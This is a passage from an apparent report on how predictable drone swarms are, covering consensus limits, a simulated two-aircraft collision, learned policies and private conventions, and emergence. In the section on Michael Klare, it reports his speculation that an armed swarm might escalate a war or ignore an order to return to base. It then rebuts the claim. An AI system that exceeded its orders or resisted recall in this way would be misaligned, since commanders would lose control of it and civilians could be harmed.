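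The trials with moving robots also showed that a group can do its job without ever agreeing on a plan. The method that evolves team plans reached a conflict-free allocation in only five of the 100 stationary trials with half the messages lost. Yet when the robots were moving and communication was degraded, it had the lowest average for the longest distance any one robot had to travel. That distance rose only from 21.9 to 24.4 grid steps as message loss went from zero to 40 per cent. A commander could have forecast the finishing time fairly well, but not which robot would visit which target. The simulation probably made all the methods look safer than they would be in practice, because it never dropped the messages that robots used to avoid colliding, whereas a real radio can lose those too.

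A developer who tunes a swarm on a perfect network may also choose the wrong settings. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, varied how many targets ahead each robot could plan. With perfect delivery, robots using the bundle auction travelled least in total when they could plan up to twelve targets ahead. With a quarter of messages lost, two was best, and keeping twelve increased total travel by 14 per cent and the longest single route by 30 per cent. They suggest that dropped messages leave more outdated commitments unresolved in longer plans. However, the method in which robots predict each other's plans still did best with long plans.

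### Why no method can guarantee agreement

Machines in a swarm must agree on some decisions, such as whether to continue a mission or turn back. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements for a method of agreeing: every working machine eventually decides, all working machines make the same decision, and a working machine proposed that decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no method can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may stop without warning.

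The other conditions are favourable, since every message eventually arrives, correctly and exactly once, and no machine sends false information. But the machines have no synchronised clocks and can't use time-outs, so they can't tell a machine that has stopped from one that is slow.

The proof starts by showing that the machines' initial votes can't always settle the outcome. Suppose they always did. Take a set of votes that leads a group of drones to continue, and change one drone's vote at a time until the set leads them to turn back. At some point, a single changed vote must change the outcome. But if the drone that cast it stops before sending anything, the others can't tell how it voted, so they must reach the same decision either way. At least one of the two sets of votes, before or after that change, therefore left the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues then show that whenever the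 outcome is open, the waiting messages can arrive in an order that keeps it open. If this keeps happening, every message gets through and the group still never decides.

The result means that every method has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a delay in one machine can keep the group waiting indefinitely. It doesn't mean that groups usually fail to agree, because such an endless run needs unlucky timing at every step.

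They mention two ways around this problem in their conclusion. Designers can make assumptions about timing, or they can accept a method that finishes with probability 1 but has no fixed deadline, such as one in which machines choose at random when they are stuck.

The usual assumption about timing is a time-out, after which the group treats a silent drone as lost. This might be two seconds. If the time-out is too short, the group will replace a drone that is still flying, and two drones may arrive at the same place. If it is too long, the group waits, and the delay matters more for drones than for databases. A database can often pause for a minute, but a fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.2 km in that time.

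Designers can also choose whether a swarm that loses contact between its members risks making conflicting decisions or making none. *Towards a Verified Model of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in Coq* (Alturki, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a payment network that adds transactions to a shared ledger in blocks. It proves that the network can't certify two different blocks in the same round, however late messages arrive, but leaves it to later work to prove that the network keeps making progress. A swarm can follow the same principle by requiring a majority of all its drones for any new decision. If ten drones split into groups of six and four, only the group of six can reassign tasks. If they split five and five, neither group can.

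A weapon should normally do nothing when the machines haven't agreed on a plan, because a strike can't be undone. In a search, it may be better to go ahead without agreement, since searching a sector twice wastes fuel but missing it may leave someone unfound. The choice affects predictability as well as safety. A commander who knows that her swarm stops when agreement is missing can rule out some outcomes without predicting which messages the machines will exchange.

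Time limits can also make behaviour change abruptly. In the coastal simulation, an interception needed both a confirmed threat and a supervisor's authorisation, and each expired after a set time. When the authorisation came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmation, a mission followed in all 20 runs. When it came 20 seconds after, no mission followed in 20 runs, because the threat stayed valid for only about 18.5 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues intended this, so that a late authorisation couldn't start a mission based on expired evidence. Anyone who knows the expiry times can foresee the result, but a supervisor who doesn't would find that the same authorisation sometimes launches an aircraft and sometimes has no effect.

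### Two aircraft sent to one target

An early version of that simulation also produced an unplanned collision. Two aircraft were hovering at 12 and 20 metres while a small intruder flew in from the sea. The sensors confirmed the intruder, and the supervisor (here a script) authorised a response. One piece of software then released a mission, and another, the dispatcher, sent the nearest aircraft to intercept.

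The authorisation remained valid for a while after the first release. During that time, the software kept releasing the mission as long as the sensors kept reconfirming the intruder. The dispatcher was supposed to ignore repeats, which it recognised by their mission number. But each release had a new number, so the dispatcher treated it as a new mission and chose the nearest aircraft again. As the intruder moved, the nearest aircraft alternated between the two, so both received orders to intercept it. They converged on it and collided.

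The aircraft's safety monitors were working, but each aircraft's only proximity sensor was a single forward-pointing laser. The two aircraft approached each other from above, below and the side as they flew to the same point at 15 metres, so neither laser detected the other aircraft. After the impact, a monitor detected the abnormal tilt and sent a command to hold position, which can't right a multirotor that has flipped over.

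Borghoff and colleagues fixed the fault by making the dispatcher recognise repeats by target instead of by mission number. The dispatcher now assigns each target once, and the chosen aircraft keeps following it. The general remedy is to ensure that receiving an order five times has the same effect as receiving it once. The system's specification had left this requirement implicit.

The collision happened in simulation, and Borghoff and colleagues don't report how many runs it affected, so it can't show how often such faults occur. A single dispatcher gave both orders, so the machines weren't disagreeing. But the collision shows how easily a fault can go unnoticed between components that each follow their own rules. When Borghoff and colleagues ran the dispatcher on its own, with fleets of one to sixteen aircraft, it always produced one interception and one observation task per mission. The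 faulty version would probably have passed that test too, because the fault lay in treating several missions against one target as separate.

If each target is assigned only once and the chosen aircraft crashes, its target has to be reassigned. The dispatcher therefore needs a rule for how long an aircraft must be silent before it counts as crashed. If that time is too short, two aircraft will again head for the same target.

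### The case for a central planner

A central planner would have prevented the mistake with the two fields. One computer would have assigned both drones from a single record of their positions, so it couldn't have sent both south by accident. If that record was out of date, the computer might still have sent B north when A was nearer. That would have wasted some fuel, but the group would have searched both fields.

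The orders still have to arrive, though. If the planner swaps the two drones' fields and only A receives the new order, both end up in the same field. The planner can tell the drones to wait until both have confirmed, but then one lost confirmation holds up the whole group. A central planner therefore prevents inconsistent decisions but can't by itself ensure that the drones carry them out consistently.

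A central planner also concentrates risk because, as Lott and Honary note, it puts communication, computation and the authority to decide in one place. If the group can't work without its planner, and the planner has a 0.95 chance of surviving the mission, the group's reliability can't exceed 0.95, however many drones it has. A central planner is a good choice for a small group that stays within reliable radio range, because the commander can forecast in some detail what each drone will do. A commander with a hundred drones behind hills or under jamming would probably do better with a shared plan, even though she could forecast only the group's overall result.

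Backup planners help, but they bring back the problem of agreement. Before a backup takes over, the drones have to agree that the old planner is gone, and drones that lose contact behind a ridge can't distinguish a working planner from a destroyed one. If six drones accept a new planner while four still follow the old one, the group has two central planners with different plans. This can be prevented by allowing a planner to give orders only while it is in contact with more than half of the drones, but the four are then left without new orders until the link returns.

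## Learned behaviour in one machine and in many

An engineer can check the map and the ranking rule to see why a planner sent a drone east of a hill, but a learned policy contains nothing similar that she can read. This matters little in conditions that resemble the training, because trials show what the policy does there.

### One policy outside its training conditions

Training adjusts a network only for situations that come up in the simulator. Suppose the simulated deck never tilted by more than ten degrees when the quadcopter learned to land on a moving deck. If a real deck tilts by twenty, the network still produces motor commands as promptly as before. Those commands may be fine or may flip the aircraft, and nothing in the network marks the point where they stop being sensible.

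Some policies work well in new conditions. Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three drones in simulation to carry a load on cables, without varying how the load's mass was distributed. In real flights, they then added objects weighing 15 per cent as much as the load, some of which could roll about. The typical position error rose only from 0.60 to 0.63 metres.

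In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race each other through gates. One version of their network read the other racers' positions from a fixed list of slots. In simulated races, drones using this version hit gates more often than they hit other drones, which Geles and colleagues attribute to empty or reordered slots. A tester who checked only for collisions between drones would have missed the more common failure.

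Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest one cause of such failures. During training, many networks develop units that output zero for every input. An unfamiliar input can later activate one of these units, which then passes an error to the rest of the network. In their 82,620 simulated experiments, which included quadcopter swarms, networks held up better under disturbance when they used a type of unit that does not get stuck at zero.

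### When the other machines are learning too

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm runs a policy many times, scores the results and makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. If a single drone is learning in a fixed simulator, the same action in the same situation has the same chance of each outcome throughout training. Those chances change when several drones learn together, because the outcome for each drone also depends on the others, whose policies keep changing.

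Geles and colleagues describe their races as a Markov game, in which each drone tries to maximise its expected reward given the policies of all the others. For two drones A and B, let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s turns into situation s′ when A does a and B does b. Let π_B(b | s) be the probability that B's current policy chooses b. The environment that A faces is then:

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

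The sum covers every action B might take. The physics in P stays the same, but every adjustment to B's policy, π_B, changes P_A.

Suppose two machines, A and B, meet head-on, and each has to swerve to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if both choose the same side, and otherwise they collide. Early in training, A swerves left 80 per cent of the time and B swerves right 80 per cent of the time. A's best response is to swerve right, which would work four times in five if B did not change, and B's is to swerve left. If both switch completely, they collide every time, because each has adapted to the other's old behaviour. If they adjust gradually instead, both drift towards swerving at random until chance leads both to favour the same side, and another training run may settle on the other side.

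Developers often make training more stable by giving the training software information that the machines won't have in flight. Zeng and colleagues used a critic, a second network that estimates how well a situation is likely to turn out, and discarded it before take-off. Training succeeded when the critic received information about all the drones. When it received only a single drone's observations, the policy learned less and its performance collapsed at the end of training.

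Once the developer freezes every policy, the other machines no longer change machine A's environment by learning. But A's policy is still adapted to the particular machines it trained with.

### Private conventions

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that swerve to avoid each other. Swerving right is an arbitrary convention. It works within the group that learned it, but fails when one of them meets a robot that learned to swerve left.

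*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example of how programs that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with others. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they score nothing. Programs trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two programs from separate training runs will usually have settled on different levers, and choosing at random among the nine would earn them only 0.11 points on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary joint training doesn't select it.

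Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and have to rely on one another's hints. One program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, other-play, shows each player a randomly relabelled version of the game during training, with the colours swapped, so that a convention tied to one colour stops working. They also tried an extra training task in which the program predicts whether each of its cards is playable. For each method they trained twelve programs and paired them with one another:

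| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary joint training with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so testing each program only with its training partner would have made all four methods look equally good. Twenty people from a board-game club also scored higher with an other-play program (15.75 on average) than with a conventionally trained one (9.15).

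Other-play is limited because the developer has to specify in advance which labels are interchangeable. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) adds that agents trained to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners that use them. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), programs trained together signalled to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, but with unfamiliar partners they stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe. Other-play helped in most kitchens, but none of the methods tested solved the problem.

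Drones can also develop private conventions. When Geles and colleagues trained four simulated drones together, each with its own network, the four learned complementary racing lines and almost never collided. When each network was raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average before crashing. An armed force could meet the same problem if it replaced lost drones with newer ones or flew two suppliers' drones together.

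In *AT-Drone*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how learned policies perform with unfamiliar partners when four simulated drones chase two or three others. Across twelve combinations of course and partners, the collision rate for policies trained by ordinary self-play ranged from 31 to 63 per cent. A method designed for unfamiliar partners lowered the rate in eleven combinations but raised it from 63 to 68 per cent on the hardest course with one kind of partner. These rates include collisions with obstacles, so the partners didn't cause every collision. But policies trained for those particular partners succeeded more often, and their advantage grew as the courses got harder.

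### One network in many machines

If every machine carries a copy of the same network, and that network trained alongside copies of itself, none of them has an unfamiliar partner. But they all share the same weaknesses. If one copy mistakes a wet road for a river, any other copy that receives nearly the same image will probably make the same mistake. The calculation for 100 search drones assumed that the machines fail independently, which is no longer true in this case.

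A choice that is sound for one machine can cause trouble when several machines make it. Geles and colleagues trained some policies to fly alone, without any information about other drones. These policies had the fastest average lap time. But when four copies raced in simulation, they all chose the same racing line, and there was an 85 per cent chance of a collision at the first gate.

Designers can make copies of the same network behave differently by giving them different inputs. Zeng and colleagues gave each drone an identity number, so that the same network could assign different drones different roles. The evidence on whether sharing a network does harm overall is mixed. Li, Mao and colleagues found that sharing often reduced both normal performance and the ability to withstand disturbances. However, their experiments included traffic lights and power grids, where different locations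 need different strategies. A follow-up analysis favoured sharing for machines of the same kind, and most drone swarms are made up of such machines.

When all the drones in a swarm run the same network, they share its errors, which is bad for reliability but can help predictability. An observer who has seen one drone mistake a wet road for a river can expect the same from the rest. A hundred drones with different networks would be less likely to go wrong together, but testers would have to study each network.

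Some developers use a single language model to direct the whole group. The operator gives an order in ordinary words, and the model turns it into tasks for the vehicles. If the model misreads the order, it can misdirect all of them. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports that drones directed this way located an incident in 95.7 per cent of 255 simulated missions and so failed in about 11. Flight time followed a law simple enough to predict how much each extra drone would help.

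*CommandSwarm* (2026) checks a language model's plans for four kinds of error: the wrong format, a broken version of the right format, an incomplete plan, and actions that the robots' software doesn't support. A plan can look plausible to a person and still be impossible to run. Software can reject such a plan before take-off, but a format check won't catch a valid plan that sends the robots to search the wrong field.

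A language model may turn the same order into different plans each time it is given. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) repeated each test ten times with the same starting conditions, usually with ten simulated drones, because the model itself could vary between runs.

### Learning after deployment

Suppose ten search drones leave the factory with the same tested policy and then fly for a month.

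If the policy is frozen, all ten drones still run the tested version at the end of the month. They can respond to earlier events in a flight. For example, the racing policies that Geles and colleagues trained have a short-term memory, which lets them take recent events into account without changing the network. But if the drones never trained to search in snow, they won't get better at it.

If each drone updates its own policy, one that spends the month over forest will learn different things from one that spends it over a town. By the end there may be ten different policies, all untested. Each drone's policy may no longer suit the way the others behave, and if the drones keep learning in flight, each again faces an environment that changes as the others learn. The group could therefore perform worse even if every drone got better at searching alone.

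With joint updates, the developer pools the recordings from all ten drones, trains one new policy and installs it on every drone. The drones stay identical to one another but no longer match the tested version, and any error the new policy has learned spreads to all ten at once. A drone that misses the update behaves in ways the others were not trained to work with. Joint updates installed between missions are still safer than individual learning in flight, because testers can examine one fixed version before it flies, although they have to decide how much to retest. Individual learning in flight leaves them no fixed version to examine, so Lundgren and Wood's objection to weapons that reprogram themselves is hardest to answer there.

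A policy may change for the worse without a drop in its average task score. Li, Mao and colleagues found that during training, a group's ability to withstand disturbances and recover from them could keep changing after its normal performance had levelled off. Using the final version of the policy gave significantly worse results than choosing a version by its normal performance, resistance to disturbances and recovery together. They studied simulated training, but the same could happen to machines in service. A swarm might search as many sectors as ever while becoming worse at coping with a faulty sensor, and a commander who watched only the search totals wouldn't notice.

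### Tests with more machines, lost machines and new partners

Geles and colleagues trained their best racing policy in simulation with four drones, then tested it on physical drones flying at up to 22 metres a second in a hall where cameras tracked every drone's position. When two or three copies raced, every drone finished. With four copies, the drones completed 91 per cent of the race on average before crashing or finishing. Three copies did about as well against a five-time Swiss champion, although training had included no human pilots. He completed only 58 per cent on average. The samples are small, with three races between four copies and four races against the champion.

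In simulation, which allowed tests with more than four copies, average completion fell gradually from about 90 per cent with four to 56 per cent with eight. Good results at the training size were therefore a poor predictor of how the policy would perform with twice as many drones.

A policy can work with far more machines than it was trained with if what each machine observes stays similar. Mahran, Gamal and colleagues (2026), in *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters*, trained a policy with three quadcopters and ran it with up to 250. Each quadcopter observes only two neighbours, however large the group, whereas each racing drone observes all its competitors. The large groups still converged, but their final positions were more spread out because information travelled slowly from neighbour to neighbour. The behaviour of the swarm as a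 whole can therefore get worse even when each machine receives the same number of inputs as in training.

Zeng and colleagues tested how three drones carrying a load together respond when one behaves differently and when one is switched off. The drones exchange no messages, and each observes only itself and the load, but each still affects the others by pulling on the load. While the drones hovered, the researchers gave one of them a different controller and made it pull the load outwards by 0.7 metres and then push it inwards by 0.3 metres. The other two compensated. The researchers later switched that drone off in flight, and it hung beneath the load. The remaining two could still move the load on command but could no longer control its rotation about one axis.

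They compared this policy with one that also received the positions and movements of all the drones. The two policies learned about equally well in training, but with the strange partner the better-informed policy had a position error of 0.42 metres, against 0.28 for the other. After the failure, when both had to follow new commands, the errors were 1.50 and 0.67 metres. The better-informed policy also made the load swing so much that the failed drone repeatedly hit the ground. Its extra information became misleading once a partner stopped behaving as expected.

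A group that passes one such test may still fail another. Li, Mao and colleagues applied thirteen kinds of disturbance to their simulated groups, including sensor noise, wrong actions and changes in physical conditions. Policies that withstood one kind often failed under another. A group could also cope with slight noise on every machine but fail when a single machine had severe noise. Evidence that a swarm can lose a drone and keep working is therefore weak evidence that it can cope with a drone that stays in the air with a bad sensor.

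### Learned policies and hand-written rules

Training with varied partners makes a learned policy more reliable. Geles and colleagues trained their best policy against its own earlier versions and twenty other policies, some of which flew fast and ignored the other aircraft. Averaged over groups of different sizes, it crashed in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for policies trained alone. Its average lap in mixed simulated races was only 0.03 seconds slower. It also performed better in large groups than a policy trained only against its own earlier versions.

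A learned policy can also be more consistent than hand-written rules. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, compared a learned controller with five others in simulations of 10 to 100 drones flying among 10 to 50 obstacles. The learned controller succeeded in about 96 to 100 per cent of cases throughout. One of the three rule-based controllers succeeded in less than 10 per cent of cases among dense obstacles, probably because its rules for avoiding different things conflicted and the drones got stuck. The two controllers that recalculated the drones' paths in flight were safe in open space but performed worse in crowded conditions.

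The learned controller also kept working when drones failed. In an exploration test that counted a place as explored only if two drones covered it at once, eight drones covered 97.7 per cent of the area. When one drone in each of two subgroups failed partway through, the remaining drones covered 98.2 per cent, and when a whole subgroup failed, the other subgroup covered 91.1 per cent. A separate planner, which gave the drones their objectives, contributed to these results.

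These results are strong evidence against assuming that learned swarms are always less reliable. They don't show that varied training causes a policy to outperform hand-written rules. Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer between group sizes to measuring distances as multiples of a reference spacing, and Geles and colleagues compared their policy only with other learned ones. Hand-written rules usually need tuning for each setting, so better-tuned rules might have narrowed the gap. Zhou and colleagues used at most 16 drones in their physical flights.

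The individual drones remained hard to predict in detail. Each drone gives different weights to its six nearest neighbours, and Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to predict those weights from distances, movements and collision risks. It explained about 62 per cent of the variation. An operator could have been fairly sure that the group would get through the obstacles, but those measurements weren't enough to predict exactly how much each drone would respond to each neighbour.

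## Emergent behaviour and how far it can be forecast

Group behaviour is emergent if it arises from interaction between machines and appears in no single machine's rules. Suppose fifty search drones take off from the same field, and each has only two rules: fly towards the nearest unsearched ground, and stay at least 100 metres from any other drone. They will probably spread out in a widening ring, even though neither rule specifies a ring.

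An operator who has watched this twice will expect the ring the third time, but the ring is still emergent, because emergence depends on how the behaviour comes about and not on whether the observer expects it. A single drone can also surprise its operator without any emergence, like the one whose planner sent it over a village to save time.

Emergent behaviour needn't be random either. If the drones' rules involve no chance, and the drones start from the same positions in the same wind, they will form the same ring every time. But a drone that chooses its route by a simulated coin toss behaves randomly even when it flies alone. Emergence also doesn't require a fault. Neither drone was faulty when A and B both flew south. But a fault in one drone can set off emergent behaviour in the rest, so investigators may find both in the same accident.

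### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a stricter definition. A state of a whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing its parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system. The external conditions include where the parts start, whatever affects them from outside and the outcome of every chance event. Simulating means applying the rules step by step, so a forecast twice as far ahead takes roughly twice as much work.

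*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates the idea by comparing a pendulum with a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is how far it swings to each side and ω depends on how fast it swings. Anyone can use this formula to find the pendulum's position an hour from now without calculating the swings in between. Nobody has such a formula for the ball in a pinball machine, so the only way to find its exact position is to follow it from one bumper to the next.

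Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to forecast. In a block of two by two live cells, every cell has three live neighbours, so the block never changes. But a pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to discover this was to run the game.

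Weak emergence doesn't require the whole to have powers that its parts lack. Bedau rejects that stronger idea as "uncomfortably like magic". He also argues that the need to simulate doesn't come from ignorance, because even a being that could calculate at any speed would still have to go through the steps. Some philosophers object that his definition is only about what people can know, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* sets out to answer them. Bedau admits that there is usually no proof that a shortcut to simulation doesn't exist. The dispute makes no practical difference to a commander who doesn't have one.

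Some behaviour is emergent in the broad sense but not in Bedau's. For example, the mistake that sent A and B south arose from their interaction, but anyone can work it out on paper from two distances and a lost message. The final size of the R pentomino meets both definitions until someone finds a way to calculate it without simulating each step.

### How a flock forms

A model of moving particles shows emergence in something closer to a swarm. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated points that move across a flat square at constant speed. At every step, each particle does the following:

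1. It averages the directions of all particles within a distance r, including its own.
2. It turns to that average direction, plus a random error.
3. It moves forward, at the same time as all the others.

In symbols, the new direction and position of particle i are:

θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t)Δt

Here θ is direction, ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction of particles within distance r, x is position, v is velocity and Δt is one time step. The error Δθ is equally likely to take any value between −η/2 and +η/2, so η measures the amount of noise. Suppose a particle and its two neighbours are heading 10, 20 and 30 degrees east of north. Their average is 20 degrees, so if η is 20 degrees, the particle's next heading will be between 10 and 30 degrees.

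Vicsek and colleagues measured order by adding up all the velocities, taking the length of the sum and dividing it by the number of particles times their speed. The measure is 1 if every particle moves in the same direction. It is 0 if half move north and half south, and close to 0 if a large number of particles move in random directions.

When the noise was high, the group had no net movement. As Vicsek and colleagues reduced it, the particles began to move together, and at low noise the measure of order came close to 1. At one density, they estimated that order in a very large group would appear once the noise, η, fell below about 2.9 radians, or errors of up to 83 degrees to either side. With 300 particles and errors of at most three degrees, widely scattered particles formed separate groups heading in different directions, while tightly packed ones all moved the same way.

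No particle's rule refers to the direction of the whole flock or to particles further away than r, so the common direction is emergent. An observer who knows the noise and density can predict that a tightly packed group will line up, but not which way it will go, because chance determines the direction.

Forecasts are least certain near the change from disorder to order. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order increases continuously from zero as the noise falls below the threshold. Baglietto, Albano and Candia (2012), in *Criticality and the Onset of Ordering in the Standard Vicsek Model*, review later studies that support this. But *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites work finding that order appears suddenly, and other work comparing the change to that between a liquid and a gas. A system that changes in this way can show hysteresis, meaning that it may be ordered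 or disordered at the same noise level, depending on whether the noise has been falling or rising.

Whether order appears abruptly or continuously as noise falls matters for prediction. If the change is abrupt, an observer who slightly underestimates the noise could forecast an orderly flock when the particles will actually be disordered. If it is continuous, a small error in the noise still matters most at the threshold, because order changes most steeply there. Physicists were still disagreeing about which description is right many years after 1995, although each particle follows a one-line rule, far shorter than the rules a drone follows.

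### The argument from emergence to unpredictability

People who think swarms are inherently unpredictable often reason roughly as follows:

1. The behaviour of a swarm is emergent.
2. Emergent behaviour cannot be predicted.
3. Therefore the behaviour of a swarm cannot be predicted.

The claim that swarm behaviour is emergent has good support. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* describes military robot swarms as imitations of natural swarms and their ability to organise themselves. In the Lieber Institute article, Trusilo moves from emergence to unpredictability in a single phrase, when he expects the Hunter 2-S swarm's use of its drones to be "innovative and, therefore, unpredictable".

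Two US Air Force majors, Byrnes and Olson, define an "emergent function weapon" in *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022) as one whose behaviour in battle depends on the emergent properties of many interacting devices. They contrast it with a conventional missile, which contains all the logic it needs. A single device from an emergent function weapon would usually be useless by itself, and none would contain any representation of the overall task. They compare the devices to ants in a terrarium, where four ants wander about with little interaction but 40 or 400 may start to organise themselves.

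Byrnes and Olson say that an emergent function is hard to predict from a system's components and becomes apparent only when the system runs. They also describe a difficulty in 1990s robotics. Researchers gave robots simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and looking for open space, and hoped that these would add up to something useful, like crossing a crowded square. It was hard to tell which behaviour would emerge from a given set of rules and situations.

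Byrnes and Olson recommend research into these weapons and expect designers to find useful behaviour through extensive simulation. They say a weapon's performance becomes apparent at runtime, "simulated or actual". Their argument therefore supports the premise that inspecting one device is not enough to forecast what the weapon will do, but not the stronger premise that nobody can forecast it. They also warn that even a successful design would probably work only in some environments and would need continual adjustment while in service. A forecast made before an adjustment might not hold afterwards.

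The defence writer Michael Klare goes much further, warning in *Swarming Our World* that a swarm might jointly adopt tactics that nobody programmed into any of its members. The Nation republished the essay on 23 February 2024 as *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*. Klare imagines commanders giving a swarm an objective and an area but not telling it how to achieve the objective. The machines might then succeed brilliantly, or they might escalate a war by destroying civilian infrastructure or communications centres that also serve nuclear forces. He thinks it "almost impossible to predict" what an armed swarm would do once cut off from human oversight, and doubts that it would obey an instruction to return to base when it lost contact.

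Klare is right that machines can develop joint tactics that nobody programmed. The four racing drones that trained together, for example, learned complementary lines around the course. But he mentions "limited test data" without naming any tests, and his talk of a "group-mind" that could override its instructions is misleading, because a swarm's behaviour consists of what its members do. If every drone's own software turns it round when it loses contact with the operator, and no message from another drone can prevent this, one can predict without a simulation that the whole swarm will turn round.

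Interaction between drones could still defeat a badly designed safeguard. Suppose each drone returns home only after a minute of complete radio silence. If the operator's signal disappears but the drones keep sending each other messages, none of them will detect a minute of silence, so the group may stay out until its batteries run low. The programmers did not intend this, although every drone followed its program. But an engineer could discover the problem by simulating just two drones, so it is a poor example of unpredictable behaviour.

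### Whether emergence rules out prediction

The premise that swarm behaviour is emergent is only partly true. If one drone removes a target from a shared list and another then skips it, the second drone is following a rule that a programmer wrote for that situation. Under central control, much of the group's behaviour may likewise be written into the controller's program. But behaviour that comes from local rules or joint training is often emergent, so the argument depends mainly on whether that behaviour can be predicted.

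Some behaviour that is emergent in the broad sense is plainly predictable, like the ring of search drones or the mistake that sent A and B south. Bedau's stricter definition supports the argument better, because it excludes every case with a known shortcut. But under that definition, one can still derive a weakly emergent state by simulation. Bedau concludes that someone who knew the rules and all the external conditions could in principle predict the system's behaviour with complete certainty.

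He acknowledges that some people would hesitate to call this prediction, because the forecaster learns the result only by watching it unfold. Even if it isn't called prediction, it is useful to a commander when she can see the result before the real mission. She can do that if a computer can simulate a thirty-minute flight in ten seconds.

External conditions are a more serious obstacle. To forecast a real swarm exactly, one would have to know every gust of wind, lost message and enemy action in advance. For this reason, Bedau says that systems open to outside influences are predictable "only in principle". The argument that swarms are unpredictable therefore succeeds if prediction means forecasting every movement of every machine, but by that standard a lorry convoy is unpredictable too.

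Tabatabaei Ghomi makes this objection to the wider claim that a process without shortcuts must be unpredictable. The lack of a shortcut rules out perfect prediction, but forecasts can be more or less precise, and nobody makes perfect forecasts of any physical system. A skilled observer might predict the pinball's position closely enough for any practical purpose without following every bounce. A forecaster can also ignore detail by predicting, for instance, how many drones will be in the eastern field instead of where each one will be. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that some processes with no shortcut at full detail have one at this coarser level.

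He gives a similar reply to an argument from computer science. The Game of Life can imitate any computer, and no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Bedau infers that no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. This is true, but some methods could still work for large families of patterns. A commander needs a forecast for one swarm in a limited range of conditions, so she would gain little more from a method that covers every conceivable swarm.

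Bedau also describes how to find regularities in weakly emergent behaviour. One example involves the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In general, the only way to tell whether a random starting pattern will quickly produce a glider is to run it. But someone who runs many random patterns will find that most do, and can measure the proportion. The result is a law about random patterns in general, not about any particular pattern.

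*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) defines emergence as occurring when an observer finds, by experiment, a short model that predicts the behaviour of the whole but that the observer couldn't have derived from the rules of the parts alone. On this definition, emergent behaviour is always predictable to some extent, because it counts as emergent only if someone has found a predictive model of it. This reverses the usual argument that emergence makes behaviour unpredictable. But a definition can't settle how predictable real swarms are, so someone still has to look for short models of them and test how well they work.

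### Millions of simulated missions

In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) looked for such models in simulated swarms. Most of the team works at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In one scenario, between four and twenty underwater vehicles search an area of seabed with sonar. Each sweeps an equal share in parallel lanes. Vehicles drop out at random, for example because of mines or mechanical failures. The area a lost vehicle searched counts only if the vehicle had passed its data to another that returned.

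In one version, neighbouring vehicles share data where their areas meet, and the survivors rearrange the search when a vehicle drops out. This is a swarm by the test of coupling. In the other, the vehicles share nothing and do not react to each other's loss, so the group is a salvo. Clark and colleagues varied the number of vehicles, the sonar range, the rate of loss and the size of the area, and also tried two communication ranges in the version with communication. They ran every combination 10,000 times, for a total of 6.48 million runs with communication and 3.24 million without.

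For each combination, they calculated the average percentage of the area that the group searched and reported back. Plotted against the number of vehicles, these averages gave dozens of different curves. But when they plotted the averages against a quantity they call the effective swarm size, the curves merged into two, one for groups that communicate and one for groups that don't. The formulas are:

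With communication: N_eff = (V × R_s) / (λ × A) × (N − 1)

Without communication: N_eff = (V × R_s) / (λ × A) × N

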